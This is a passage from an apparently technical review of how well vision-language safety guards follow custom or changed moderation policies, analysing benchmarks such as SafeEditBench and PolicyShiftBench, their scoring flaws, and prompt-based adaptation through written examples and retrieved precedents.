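SafeEditBench is the five-policy test on which Piao and colleagues compared SFT with RL. It pairs unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's test set with edited versions that change only the offending part, to test whether a guard detects small details. People labeled both versions under each policy, so the benchmark also tests whether the guard follows the policy it is given.

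Google's Gemini wrote the policies, which Piao and colleagues print in full:

- **Policy 1** allows offensive, shocking and adult content. It still forbids threats, fraud and incitement to violence against a specific person, but none of the test pictures break those rules.
- **Policy 2** forbids hate propaganda, gore and the promotion of self-harm. It has no rule on sexual content.
- **Policy 3** resembles an ordinary platform's rules, with bans on pornography, false medical claims and deceptive advertising.
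- **Policy 4** reads like the rules of an authoritarian state. It forbids flaunting extreme wealth and sharing health advice that the state has not approved.
- **Policy 5** reads like the rules of a theocracy. It forbids any kiss and requires women's clothing to cover them from neck to ankles.

The team describes policies 3 and 4 as reflecting widely accepted norms, which is hard to square with the text of policy 4.

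Some labels are also debatable. Policy 5 forbids physical intimacy but allows art that shows couples in a "modest, non-physical embrace". The labelers marked a picture of a couple embracing as unsafe, which is reasonable, but the policy also gives some support for marking it safe.

The team wanted to make some pictures safer and others more harmful, but the editor would not produce harmful ones. Every edited picture is the safer one in its pair, so a guard could score better by detecting traces of editing. This clue is less reliable under policy 5, which 59% of the pictures violate. Only half of the pictures are unedited, so some edited ones must violate it too.

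#### How the scores work

The score is accuracy under policy 1 and F1 under the other four. The overall score is supposed to be the macro-average of the five, which weights each policy equally.

Policy 1 allows every picture, so a guard that always answers "safe" scores 100 under it and 0 under the other four policies, for an average of 20. A guard that always answers "unsafe" scores 0 under policy 1 but gets an F1 of 74 under policy 5 (100% recall and 59% precision), which is higher than the 70 that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored by judging the pictures. GLM-4V-9B, another general-purpose VLM, scored 73 under policy 5 but flagged every picture under policy 1. A good score under one policy is weak evidence that a guard reads the policy unless it also does well under policies that require different verdicts.

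The published overall scores don't match the stated method. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, scored 100, 0, 0, 42.4 and 0 under the five policies. Those scores average 28.5, but its reported overall score is 22.7. The reported figures fit a single F1 computed over the cases from all five policies together. A guard that always answers "safe" scores 0 on that measure instead of 20, but the measure gives more weight to policies with many violations, such as policy 5.

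The size of the test is also unclear. Piao and colleagues report 128 images in one place and 62 pairs (124 images) in another. Each accuracy under policy 1 matches a whole number of correct answers out of 118, which suggests 59 pairs. Song and colleagues count 601 cases, or about 120 images under five policies. The test is small by any of these counts. With 118 images, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points in either direction.

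SafeEditBench labels each picture under every policy, so it could support a stricter score that checks whether a guard changes its verdict on a picture when the policy requires it. Neither way of computing the overall score checks this.

### PolicyShiftBench

Song and colleagues designed PolicyShiftBench around policy flips. Each of its 2,000 cases pairs one of 265 pictures with a bundle of seven policies. Each picture appears in seven or eight cases on average, and 262 of them are safe in some cases and unsafe in others.

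The test has two splits of 1,000 cases, each with 500 safe and 500 unsafe cases:

| Split | Pictures | Policies | Relation to PolicyShiftGuard's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 130 | 16 | Same policies, different pictures |
| Shift | 152 | 12 | Different policies and pictures |

Seventeen pictures appear in both splits. The distinction between familiar and held-out policies applies only to PolicyShiftGuard, because other developers trained their guards on neither set.

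The held-out policies cover the same seven categories as the training policies, use the same format and rely on the same checklist of facts about each picture. The Shift Split therefore tests guards on new rules only within familiar subjects.

The splits also differ in subject matter. Nudity accounts for 386 of the Adaptive cases but 66 of the Shift cases, while cultural and religious sensitivities rise from 92 cases to 255. If a guard does worse on the Shift Split, the cause could be harder subjects, unfamiliar policies, or both. Comparing its drop with the drop of a model trained on neither split helps separate these causes.

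#### How reliable are the labels?

The labels come from the same checklist method as PolicyShiftGuard's training labels. Three VLMs filled in the checklist for the 8,973 pictures that the team processed, and all three agreed on 97.5% of the answers. That agreement is less reassuring because many of the questions must have been easy. For example, a model is unlikely to see a license plate in a close-up of a bowl of soup. The models may also share some mistakes, and PolicyShiftGuard could be marked correct for repeating them.

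Song's team therefore had people check the labels in two ways. Reviewers who saw the picture and the policies but not the label gave the correct verdict in 88% of Adaptive cases and 90% of Shift cases. Reviewers who also saw the label judged it reasonable in 95% of cases in both splits. The 95% figure may be somewhat too high, because seeing an answer makes it easier to accept.

The gap between the two figures suggests that people sometimes misapply a policy even when the correct answer is clear afterwards. It also means that a guard with 90% accuracy performs about as well as a careful person, and that gains above 95% may partly reflect agreement with faulty labels.

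#### Policy Shift Score

To compute the Policy Shift Score (PSS), Song and colleagues group the cases that share a picture and a target category, such as nudity. Within each group, they form every possible pair of one safe case and one unsafe case. Then:

group score = pairs with both verdicts correct / all pairs in the group

PSS = average of the group scores

For example, a classical oil painting of a nude can be tested against four of the nudity policies in the Adaptive Split. The policies for social media and creative communities allow nudity in art. The family policy forbids it, and so does the policy for lingerie shops, which requires garments to cover the model. The painting is therefore safe under two policies and unsafe under the other two, and matching each safe case with each unsafe one gives four pairs. The table shows how four guards would score.

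| Guard | Social media | Creative community | Family | Lingerie shop | Accuracy | F1 | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 50% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Misses the lingerie shop's rule | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | 75% | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Follows all four policies | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 100% | 1 | 1 |

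Both guards that never change their answer get a group score of zero, because each gets one answer wrong in every pair. F1 doesn't distinguish the always-unsafe guard from the one that follows three of the four policies.

Real models show the same problem. On the Adaptive Split, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 65.9, slightly below the 66.7 it would have gotten by flagging everything. Its accuracy was 50.0%, and its PSS was 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 100.

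PSS averages over groups so that pictures with many cases don't dominate. A group with four safe and four unsafe cases has 16 pairs, but it counts no more than a group with a single pair.

Only a PSS well above 25 is good evidence that a guard follows the policy, because a guard that guessed at random on each case would get both sides of a pair right a quarter of the time and score about 25. A guard that scores 2 is giving nearly the same answer whatever the policy. A guard could score between 2 and 25 because irrelevant details, such as the other policies in the bundle, sometimes change its verdict.

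A PSS of 100 is not a realistic target either. The team reports no PSS for its human reviewers, but if their errors were independent, the reviewers would get both sides right in about 77% of Adaptive pairs and 81% of Shift pairs.

#### What PSS leaves out

The Shift Split has only one policy each for nudity, privacy and text in pictures, so for images in these categories, a flip can occur only if another policy in the bundle changes the label. The held-out privacy policy is the bank's, which allows only identity documents and bank cards. It is among the best tests of whether a guard can follow a written policy instead of common sense, but it probably contributes little to PSS. The larger PolicyShiftGuard scored 70.4 on PSS despite getting only 15% of the Shift Split's privacy cases right.

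Accuracy by category can reveal such failures, but it again lets a guard score well in some categories by always answering "safe", because the labels are balanced across each split but not within each category. Qwen3.5-2B caught no violations on the Shift Split, where its accuracy was 97% on drugs and other regulated goods and 0% on privacy. The 97% is therefore not evidence that it understands drug policies.

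Some of the published scores also seem to omit cases. Qwen3.5-2B has an accuracy of 66.4% and an F1 of 18.2 on the Adaptive Split. With 500 safe and 500 unsafe cases, that accuracy would require it to catch at least 164 violations, which would put its F1 at 49 or higher. The figures probably leave out answers that the scoring software couldn't read. This could inflate the scores of a model that often fails to give a usable answer, so they are not directly comparable with those of a model that always gives one.

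The number of cases also makes the test look more precise than it is. Cases that share a picture are not independent, since a guard that misses a detail in the picture may get all of them wrong. Each split has 1,000 cases but only 130 or 152 pictures, and the effective sample size for the margin of error is closer to the number of pictures.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only static images and a limited set of policies, nearly all written in English and in the same structured style. Each policy is a short list of what it blocks and allows, and none reads like a legal document. Meta's moderation policy, by contrast, has more than 26,000 words. A guard with a high PSS might still miss the relevant exception in a policy that long.

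## How well guards follow policies they were not trained on

Guards do well on policies that differ slightly from the ones they were trained on, but often fail on policies that are completely different. Exempting a familiar category, for example, changes one passage in a prompt that appeared thousands of times in the guard's training, while a bank's rule that allows only identity documents has almost nothing in common with an ordinary safety policy.

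### Small changes to a familiar policy

LlavaGuard's exemption test is the closest to training. The test pictures are new, but the guard was trained on the same nine categories, default policy and exemption wording. Helff and colleagues report a PES of 89.9 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 87.1 for the 0.5-billion version. Exemptions are evidently easy to learn, since by the formula for PES even the small version passed 86% of the exempted pictures while missing only 13% of ordinary unsafe ones.

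A capable general-purpose model can follow some of these policies without any guard training. GPT-4o's PES of 77.3 implies that it passed 82% of the exempted pictures. It wrongly passed 44% of ordinary unsafe pictures. This 38-point gap is about half of LlavaGuard's, but GPT-4o was not trained on LlavaGuard's samples.

Google's team ran the 7-billion-parameter LlavaGuard twice on Google's own test pictures, once with LlavaGuard's policy and once with that whole policy replaced by the Google policy under test. The team scored both runs against Google's policy. The F1 scores below come from *ShieldGemma 2*, and the shares of harmless pictures flagged are calculated from its other figures.

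| Subject | F1, LlavaGuard's policy | F1, Google's policy | Harmless flagged, LlavaGuard's policy | Harmless flagged, Google's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 63.0 | 80.0 | 66% | 31% |
| Danger | 80.3 | 85.8 | 100% | 39% |
| Violence | 53.8 | 57.0 | 81% | 71% |

LlavaGuard matched Google's labels better when it was given Google's policy, as expected of a guard that reads its policy. But the prompt template also changed, from a request for JSON to a yes-or-no question. A single short policy may also give a guard fewer reasons to flag a picture than nine categories do, regardless of what the policy says. A cleaner test would have used the same template with two short policies that disagree about the same pictures.

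LlavaGuard's safety training also gave it no clear advantage here. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model, matched or slightly outscored LlavaGuard on all three subjects with the same prompt, scoring 80.3, 91.0 and 57.3.

Piao and colleagues tested Google's ShieldGemma 2 on UnsafeBench with OpenAI's rules in the prompt. Its F1 was 72.9 on sexual content and 57.5 on violence, two subjects it was trained for, but only 15.0 on self-harm. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.3 on self-harm. ShieldGemma 2 may have applied Google's narrower rule on self-harm instead of the broader one in the prompt, or its training data may have included too few pictures of self-harm.

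### What fine-tuning can take away

SafeEditBench's five policies differ in wording, and often in substance, from the training policies of every guard below. Policy 1 allows every picture in the test, and policy 5 is the strictest.

| Model | Guard training | Policy 1 | Policy 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 47 | 70 | 48.7 |
| SafeGuard-VL, RL only | RL on LlavaGuard's data | 44 | 65 | 45.6 |
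| LlavaGuard-7B | SFT on LlavaGuard's data | 49 | 65 | 44.2 |
| QwenGuard-7B | SFT on LlavaGuard's data | 16 | 52 | 32.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | SFT on Google's data | 45 | 51 | 27.5 |

The untuned base model scored 48.7 overall, higher than all four guards, but this doesn't show that it follows policies well. GLM-4V-9B scored 41.2 even though it seems to have flagged nearly every picture, so 48.7 is only a little better than a model could score by ignoring both the picture and the policy.

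The base model's slight lead over the RL version could be chance on such a small test, but its lead over QwenGuard is too large to be chance. Under policy 1, QwenGuard got 84% of the pictures wrong and the base model 53%.

It is less clear what QwenGuard-7B lost. Half of the pictures are edited versions with the offending part removed, so at 84% it must have failed on at least two thirds of those as well. Sticking strictly to its training policy wouldn't explain that. The smaller QwenGuard-3B scored 0 under both policy 1 and policy 5, which a guard can't do by always giving the same verdict. Most likely, many of its answers contained no usable verdict and counted as errors. If so, part of QwenGuard-7B's loss may also come from not answering in the requested form, as when it replied to a question about cars with a safety review. An operator might avoid that part of the loss by using the guard's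 original template.

LlavaGuard-7B complicates the case against SFT. It was trained with SFT on the same kind of data as QwenGuard but scored 11 points higher. Piao's team reports no score for LlavaGuard's base model, so it is unknown whether SFT lowered LlavaGuard's score.

Majumdar and colleagues provide better evidence that the problem isn't limited to QwenGuard, because they have no guard of their own. On their random sample of Bluesky posts, Meta's Llama Guard reached an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for its base model. Putting Bluesky's full policy in the prompt didn't close the gap. Meta built Llama Guard to check conversations with chatbots, so a low score on social media posts is unsurprising, but a guard that applied the policy should have recovered much of the difference. The sample contains only 27 unsafe posts, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

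#### Training on one policy, testing on five

Piao's comparison of SFT and RL on single policies also included policy 4. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the policy used in training and its average score on the other four, before and after each run.

| Trained on | Method | That policy | Other four policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | SFT | 47 → 100 | 50 → 0 |
| Policy 1 | RL | 47 → 50 | 50 → 48 |
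| Policy 4 | SFT | 71 → 74 | 44 → 44 |
| Policy 4 | RL | 71 → 75 | 44 → 44 |
| Policy 5 | SFT | 70 → 84 | 44 → 43 |
| Policy 5 | RL | 70 → 73 | 44 → 43 |

Piao and colleagues conclude that existing guardrail approaches cannot generalize across policies, but performance collapsed completely only after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on policy 1. In the other five runs, the average on the remaining policies hardly changed.

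Some scores under individual policies changed more than the averages. SFT on policy 4 raised accuracy under policy 1 by 15 points and lowered F1 under policy 5 by 12, as we would expect if the model had simply become more lenient. None of the six runs made the model noticeably better, on average, at policies it hadn't trained on. An operator who fine-tunes a guard on today's policy should therefore not expect it to follow next year's policy any better, and should avoid training data in which one verdict is always right.

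### Policies held out from training

PolicyShiftBench is more demanding because it uses seven policies at once and its score, PSS, depends on policy flips. The table shows results from Song and colleagues, and its last three columns cover only the 12 policies they held out of PolicyShiftGuard's training.

| Model | Average PSS | Held-out PSS | Held-out accuracy | Held-out F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
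| SafeGuard-VL, RL only | 4.0 | 1.6 | 51.0 | 39.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.8 | 0.0 | 50.7 | 12.1 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 9.6 | 9.1 | 49.9 | 39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8 | 11.8 | 53.5 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 48.4 | 68.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6 | 55.9 | 78.3 | 74.2 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 64.8 | 50.5 | 61.1 | 47.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 72.1 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 67.0 |

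Song's team tested six guards from other developers. The guards' average PSS ranged from 1.6 to 10.5, well below the roughly 25 expected from random guessing.

Fine-tuning can't fully explain that, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 4.8 without any guard training, so it had little ability to lose on this test. Perhaps a model of its size can respond somewhat to one policy, as in SafeEditBench, but fails when given seven together.

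The format also put ShieldGemma 2 at a disadvantage, because Google designed it to check one policy per call. It might have scored higher with seven separate calls. SafeGuard-VL may have scored poorly for a different reason, since Song's team tested the version trained with RL alone. Piao's SafeEditBench results also come from RL-only versions. The complete SafeGuard-VL has results only on UnsafeBench, which has a single policy.

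GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash follow unfamiliar policies about half the time, although neither was trained as a guard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also a leading commercial model, but it scores only 18.8.

#### Why PolicyShiftGuard's score drops

PolicyShiftGuard-7B's F1 falls from 86.8 on familiar policies to 67.0 on held-out ones, and its accuracy falls from 86.3% to 69.9%. The held-out cases aren't harder in general, since people did slightly better on them than on the familiar ones, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 78.3%.

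Most of the drop comes from the bank's policy, the only held-out policy on privacy. PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 127 of the 150 privacy cases wrong, which is more than 40% of all its errors on held-out policies. Without the privacy cases, its accuracy would be 86% on familiar policies and 80% on held-out ones.

PolicyShiftGuard's training explains the failure. It included four privacy policies, all of which block identity documents and allow landscapes. The bank's policy reverses both rules. Nearly all of the 150 cases show something other than a document, so the correct answer is "unsafe", but the guard passed most of them, as it would have under the privacy policies it was trained on. Matched pairs had trained it to adjust to changes in which things a policy forbids, but not to handle a policy that forbids everything except one thing.

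Gemini 3 Flash got 92% of these cases right, which is why it beats PolicyShiftGuard-7B on held-out accuracy and F1 despite its lower PSS. On the other held-out policies, the order reverses. The published scores imply roughly these rates:

| Held-out policies | PolicyShiftGuard-7B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, bank's policy | 15% | 92% |
| Violations caught, all other policies | 81% | 50% |
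| Allowed pictures wrongly blocked | 21% | 6% |

Gemini followed the most unusual policy but missed half of the violations of the more ordinary ones. An operator whose rules list forbidden things would catch more violations with PolicyShiftGuard but also get more false alarms. PolicyShiftGuard is useless for a rule like the bank's without further training, which Gemini doesn't need. Gemini took 6 seconds per picture in these tests, compared with 0.16 for PolicyShiftGuard-7B.

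### Rules added and removed

*SingGuard* reports a different test, in which individual rules are added to or removed from the operator's list. Its 2,000 examples form four groups of 500, one for each combination of the verdict under SingGuard's default rules and the correct verdict under the list in the prompt. The table compares SingGuard's slow mode with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

| Verdict under default rules | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard | Change |
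|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% | +23.4 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% | +19.0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% | −1.6 |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% | −2.8 |
| Average | | 64.7% | 74.2% | +9.5 |

In the first two rows, the content breaks a newly added rule. In the third, the rule that would normally forbid the content is missing from the list, so the guard should let it pass.

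All of the improvement comes from enforcing new rules. Across the four groups, SingGuard caught 66% of violations and wrongly flagged 18% of allowed content, compared with 45% and 16% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A guard that had only become stricter would have raised many more false alarms, so SingGuard seems to have learned to follow new rules.

SingGuard did not learn to ignore rules that are missing from the policy. It still flagged 28% of the content that only a missing rule would forbid. *SingGuard* concludes that a guard must know when a risk falls outside the active policy and avoid blocking too much, but the table shows no progress on this. The last two groups have only 500 examples each, so their small declines could be chance. The operator in the earlier example listed only gambling, but the guard would probably still block some pictures of illegal weapons sales.

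An accuracy of 74% is modest, since a guard that always answered "safe" would get 50%. The score may also somewhat overstate how well the guard follows unfamiliar policies. Models proposed and checked the new rules in this test, much as they did for SingGuard's training data, so the test rules probably resemble the training rules in style. Rules written by a platform's lawyers might be harder for the guard to follow.

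### Which categories are hardest

Song and colleagues find that nudity and violence are easier for many models because the evidence is obvious, while regulated goods, brands, privacy and text in images need closer inspection. Their held-out results only partly support this.

Accuracy is most informative in the three categories with a fairly even mix of safe and unsafe cases. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a tiny model that almost always answered "safe", serves as a baseline:

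| Category, held-out policies | Qwen3.5-0.8B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | PolicyShiftGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, hate and self-harm | 53% | 57% | 62% | 77% |
| Copyright and brands | 47% | 69% | 56% | 81% |
| Cultural and religious sensitivities | 48% | 71% | 83% | 81% |

Violence is one of the hardest categories for the two commercial models, which barely beat the baseline on it. Of the two held-out violence policies, the one for news archives is stricter about fictional bloodshed than real bloodshed, and the one for gaming and creative platforms centers on fiction. A model can easily detect blood, but it must also decide whether the scene is real and then apply a rule that may conflict with how it would otherwise rank real and fictional violence.

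Difficulty therefore depends at least as much on the rule as on the subject. PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 91% of privacy cases right under familiar policies but 15% under the bank's policies. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same change raised accuracy from 78% to 92%.

### What a larger model buys

Size makes little difference under familiar policies and a large one under unfamiliar ones. Two families of guards show the same pattern:

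| Guard | Test | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, 0.5B and 7B | Exemptions of the trained kind (PES) | 87.1 | 89.9 |
| LlavaGuard, 0.5B and 7B | SafeEditBench | 30.5 | 44.2 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 3B and 7B | Familiar policies (F1) | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 3B and 7B | Held-out policies (F1) | 47.8 | 67.0 |

A test on the training policy would therefore mislead an operator choosing between the two sizes, because the small version costs less and performs almost as well on that policy, and its weakness appears only after someone rewrites the policy.

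Without guard training, models improve slowly as they get larger. The average PSS of Qwen2.5-VL rises from 2.4 with 3 billion parameters to 4.8 with 7 billion, 9.4 with 32 billion and 27.4 with 72 billion. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which Song's team built on the 7-billion-parameter model, scores 72.1. On SingGuard's changed rules, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by only 2.5 points, about a quarter of SingGuard's lead over the 8-billion-parameter model. Suitable training is thus a much more efficient way to improve policy following than using a model ten times larger, at least for policies that resemble those in training.

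### Newer general models on real policies

Most of the policies in these tests are short and were written for the tests. Majumdar's team tested newer general-purpose models on Bluesky's real policy, including Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and the open-weight models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. The posts in that test contain text and often images.

One of their test sets has 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not moderated but that closely resemble posts it had. People judged 35% of them unsafe. With the full policy in the prompt, the four models reached F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.83, compared with 0.51 for flagging everything. On the random posts, which contain far fewer violations, they scored between 0.41 and 0.60. All four scored 0.92 on posts Bluesky had already moderated, but 84% of those posts are unsafe, so flagging everything would give 0.91.

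The models used the policy's details. When given only a list of labels and definitions, they flagged far more of the random posts than people did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. However, the test covered only one policy, much of which agrees with common sense, so a model could do well on it and still fail when a policy requires an unusual verdict.

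In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke down published policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 single rules and 92 relations between rules. For instance, an exception for raising awareness overrides a ban on depicting sexual violence, while a ban on praising violence applies only if the post praises it. They then tested ten general-purpose and safety-oriented VLMs on separate steps of the moderation decision to find where the models go wrong.

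The models were weakest at working out how the rules relate. The best model reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each type of answer) of 64.8, and some safety-oriented models scored below 7. This task involves only the policy text, so difficulty interpreting images can't explain the low scores. Scores below 7 suggest that some of these models could do little except issue verdicts, which would fit QwenGuard's trouble with other questions.

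Another task tested whether models could tell if they had enough information to decide. For example, a guard can't decide the smoker case under the news site's policy without the article. The best macro-F1 was 64.5, even though the question had only two possible answers. Most image guards couldn't report that information was missing even if they recognized it, because they can output only "safe" or "unsafe".

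### Customizable according to whom?

Developers claim much more flexibility for their guards than these results support. Helff and colleagues say LlavaGuard can assess arbitrary safety policies, and Piao and colleagues say the same of SafeGuard-VL. *ShieldGemma 2* invites users to write a "bespoke policy", but says Google tuned the guard for only three policies and reports no test of a custom one. All three guards accept any policy text, but on the evidence so far, they follow unfamiliar policies poorly or not at all.

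Each developer's guard also came first on the developer's own test of changing policies:

| Test | Best guard | That guard's result on another team's test |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's exemptions | LlavaGuard-7B | 44.2 on SafeEditBench, below an untuned model |
| SafeEditBench, as first published | SafeGuard-VL, RL on edited pairs | PSS of 4.0 on PolicyShiftBench, for the version without edited pairs |
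| SingGuard's changed rules | SingGuard | None with changing policies |
| PolicyShiftBench | PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 61.7 on SafeEditBench |

A team that writes both the training and test policies will tend to use the same format and the same idea of what a policy change looks like. Its guard learns both, which can raise its score on that team's test without any cheating. Even on its own team's test, SafeGuard-VL beat its base model by less than a point.

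PolicyShiftGuard is the exception in the last column. On SafeEditBench it beat its own base model by 13 points and SafeGuard-VL's best version by 12, although Piao's policies look quite different from Song's and come one at a time instead of in bundles of seven. This is the best evidence so far that training can improve a guard's response to policies from another source, but Song's team ran the test itself, on only about 120 pictures. The two teams with no guard of their own to promote can't confirm the result, because neither tested PolicyShiftGuard. *RuleSafe-VL* appeared before it, and Majumdar's team tested only one specialized guard, Llama Guard.

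## Adapting a guard to a new policy without retraining

If a guard misapplies a new policy, the operator can change what it receives with each picture instead of retraining it. The operator can add a few examples described in words, add past decisions about similar pictures, or rewrite the rules so that they are easier to check. Because the guard's parameters stay the same, the operator can try a change the same day and undo it just as quickly.

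### Examples written in words

Language models often do a task better after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The examples for an image guard would normally be pictures, but an operator who has just forbidden something may have no pictures of it. Xu and colleagues therefore gave SafeVision text-only examples.

Suppose the children's app wants to forbid gambling. The method has four steps:

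1. The operator writes a definition, such as "no gambling".
2. A language model called the policy parser turns it into a structured policy. In SafeVision's format, each category has a line stating what it covers and a list of typical content, such as slot machines and betting slips.
3. The operator adds examples. Each one describes an imaginary picture and gives the correct answer.
4. SafeVision receives the policy, the examples and the real picture.

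One of the examples might be:

```
Image: friends placing chips on a roulette table
Correct response:
{
  "IMAGE_CONTENT": "Several people bet chips at a roulette table.",
  "MODERATION_REASON": "The image shows people gambling.",
  "MODERATION_RESULT": {"Gambling": true}
}
```

This can work without pictures because SafeVision's base model probably learned what a roulette table looks like in its general training. The example only has to connect roulette tables to the new category.

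Xu's team tested the method on eight categories that SafeVision's training set doesn't list: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. Every model received the new policy and four written examples. SafeVision's 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as the general-purpose models GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-26B, and much better than LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3.

SafeVision's training policy already covers most of these categories. It forbids alcohol, drugs and guns under one category, fires under another and bullying under a third, and its violence category includes injuries. Only gambling and cults have no obvious counterpart. For the rest, the guard had to separate out part of a category it was trained on, which is easier than flagging content it had been trained to allow.

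The test also doesn't include cases where the same image is judged under opposite policies. Xu and colleagues show one such case separately, in which they pair an artwork of a nude figure with an instruction to treat nude art as adult content, and then with an instruction to treat it as normal. SafeVision followed both instructions, while GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-26B did not. However, this is a single picture that the developers chose.

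When the team varied the number of examples from zero to ten, the 8-billion-parameter version generally improved up to four and then got worse, perhaps because it relied too heavily on the examples. It also did better when the examples included detailed explanations in JSON. The 2-billion-parameter version did poorly with every number and format of examples. It kept using the categories it was trained on even when the prompt defined new ones, so it might classify a bottle of wine as "weapons and substance abuse" when the operator had defined a category for alcohol.

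Written examples also slow a guard down and can lower its accuracy on familiar categories. Four examples raised SafeVision's time per picture from 0.31 to 0.77 seconds on one H100, a newer Nvidia chip than the A100. On SafeVision's main test set, four examples lowered GPT-4o's score from 83.4% to 75.0% but raised InternVL2.5-26B's from 53.4% to 64.8%. The test has ten categories, so the examples may have biased GPT-4o toward the few they covered. An operator who adds examples for gambling should check that the guard still recognizes other categories, such as weapons.

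### Past decisions as precedents

Written examples are the same for every picture. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, choose a different example for each one, much as a court looks for an earlier case with similar facts. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI.)

A precedent consists of a picture, a caption, the rule that applies, a verdict and a rationale. To build one, a person first labels a picture. For example, they might label a photograph of a smoker "unsafe" under a children's app's drug rule. A VLM then writes a caption, decides whether the photograph breaks the rule and explains why. If its verdict matches the person's label, the software stores the case as a precedent.

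If the VLM describes only "a man relaxing on a sofa" and answers "No", the software tells it that the analysis was wrong. The VLM then checks its caption for objects it missed or misread and writes a new one that might mention the joint. It judges the picture again, and the software stores the case only if the second verdict is right.

When a new picture arrives, the software uses CLIP to find the most similar stored picture. The guard describes the new picture, receives the rule and rationale from that precedent, and answers "Yes" or "No". It doesn't see the rest of the policy, so the search determines which rule the guard applies.

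Yang and colleagues tested this on UnsafeBench with 16 labeled pictures for each of the 11 categories, 176 in total. They didn't tell the models which category a picture might violate. The table gives F1 scores without fine-tuning.

| Model | All 11 rules in the prompt | One retrieved precedent |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B | 0.552 | 0.613 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.569 | 0.691 |
| GPT-4o | 0.584 | 0.726 |

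Much of the gain seems to come from finding the right rule. In a second test, where the models were given one rule at a time to check, precedents added 6 points to GPT-4o's F1 instead of 14, and 1.5 points to LLaVA's instead of 6.

Precedents helped most where the policy forbids things that most people wouldn't call unsafe, which is also where the guards in earlier tests had the most trouble. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.74 on pictures about disease and health treatment, which UnsafeBench's policy forbids, and from 0.29 to 0.66 on spam. It fell slightly on sexual content, where the model's default judgments already match the rule fairly well.

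The precedent has to be relevant, however. Randomly chosen examples lowered LLaVA's F1 to 0.336, far below its score with no examples at all.

The self-criticism step raised the share of labeled pictures that became precedents from 75% to 90%, and F1 rose from 0.726 to 0.794. But the question has only two possible answers, so telling the VLM that it was wrong reveals the right one. Some of the revised rationales may defend an answer that the VLM chose only because its first was rejected. The remaining 10% of pictures, which the VLM gets wrong twice, never become precedents. They probably include the cases where the operator's standard differs most from the VLM's, so the operator would benefit from writing those rationales by hand.

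Yang's team also treated each category in turn as new, using 16 labeled pictures for it and 160 for each of the others. Its method reached an average F1 of 0.659 on the new category, compared with 0.492 for a model fine-tuned in LlavaGuard's style. Most of the difference was in recall, which was 65% for the team's method and 36% for the other model. This version of the method included fine-tuning on precedents, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

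#### Changing the policy by changing the labels

Each precedent reflects the policy in force when somebody labeled it. If the cannabis shop decides to allow pictures of people smoking, its old precedents will keep biasing the guard toward the old rule until somebody corrects them.

In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a policy change on posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Moderators had sorted a library of 40,000 posts into four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between men and women. The system finds the 16 stored posts most similar to a new one and labels it by a vote among those that are similar enough. If none is, the new post goes to a person. No part of the system reads the policy, so an operator changes the policy by relabeling stored posts.

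The team then revised the policy, which changed the correct label of a fifth of the posts. After the library was updated, average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, and recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. Class-RAG, an earlier system that shows retrieved examples to a fine-tuned model, fell from 79.5% to 66.0% in precision and by a similar amount in recall. Class-RAG seems to have adapted very little, since a system that ignored the revision would lose about a fifth of its correct answers, which would have put Class-RAG at around 64%.

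Relabeling is a lot of work, though, since a fifth of the library is about 8,000 posts. The library also covers only one subject, so a new rule about gambling would have no effect until people had labeled posts about gambling.

#### Precedents or the written policy?

Majumdar and colleagues compared giving models Bluesky's full policy with giving them ten past decisions for each of Bluesky's labels, along with ten safe posts. On random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. The examples made the open model Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower, because it had to process many extra images for each post.

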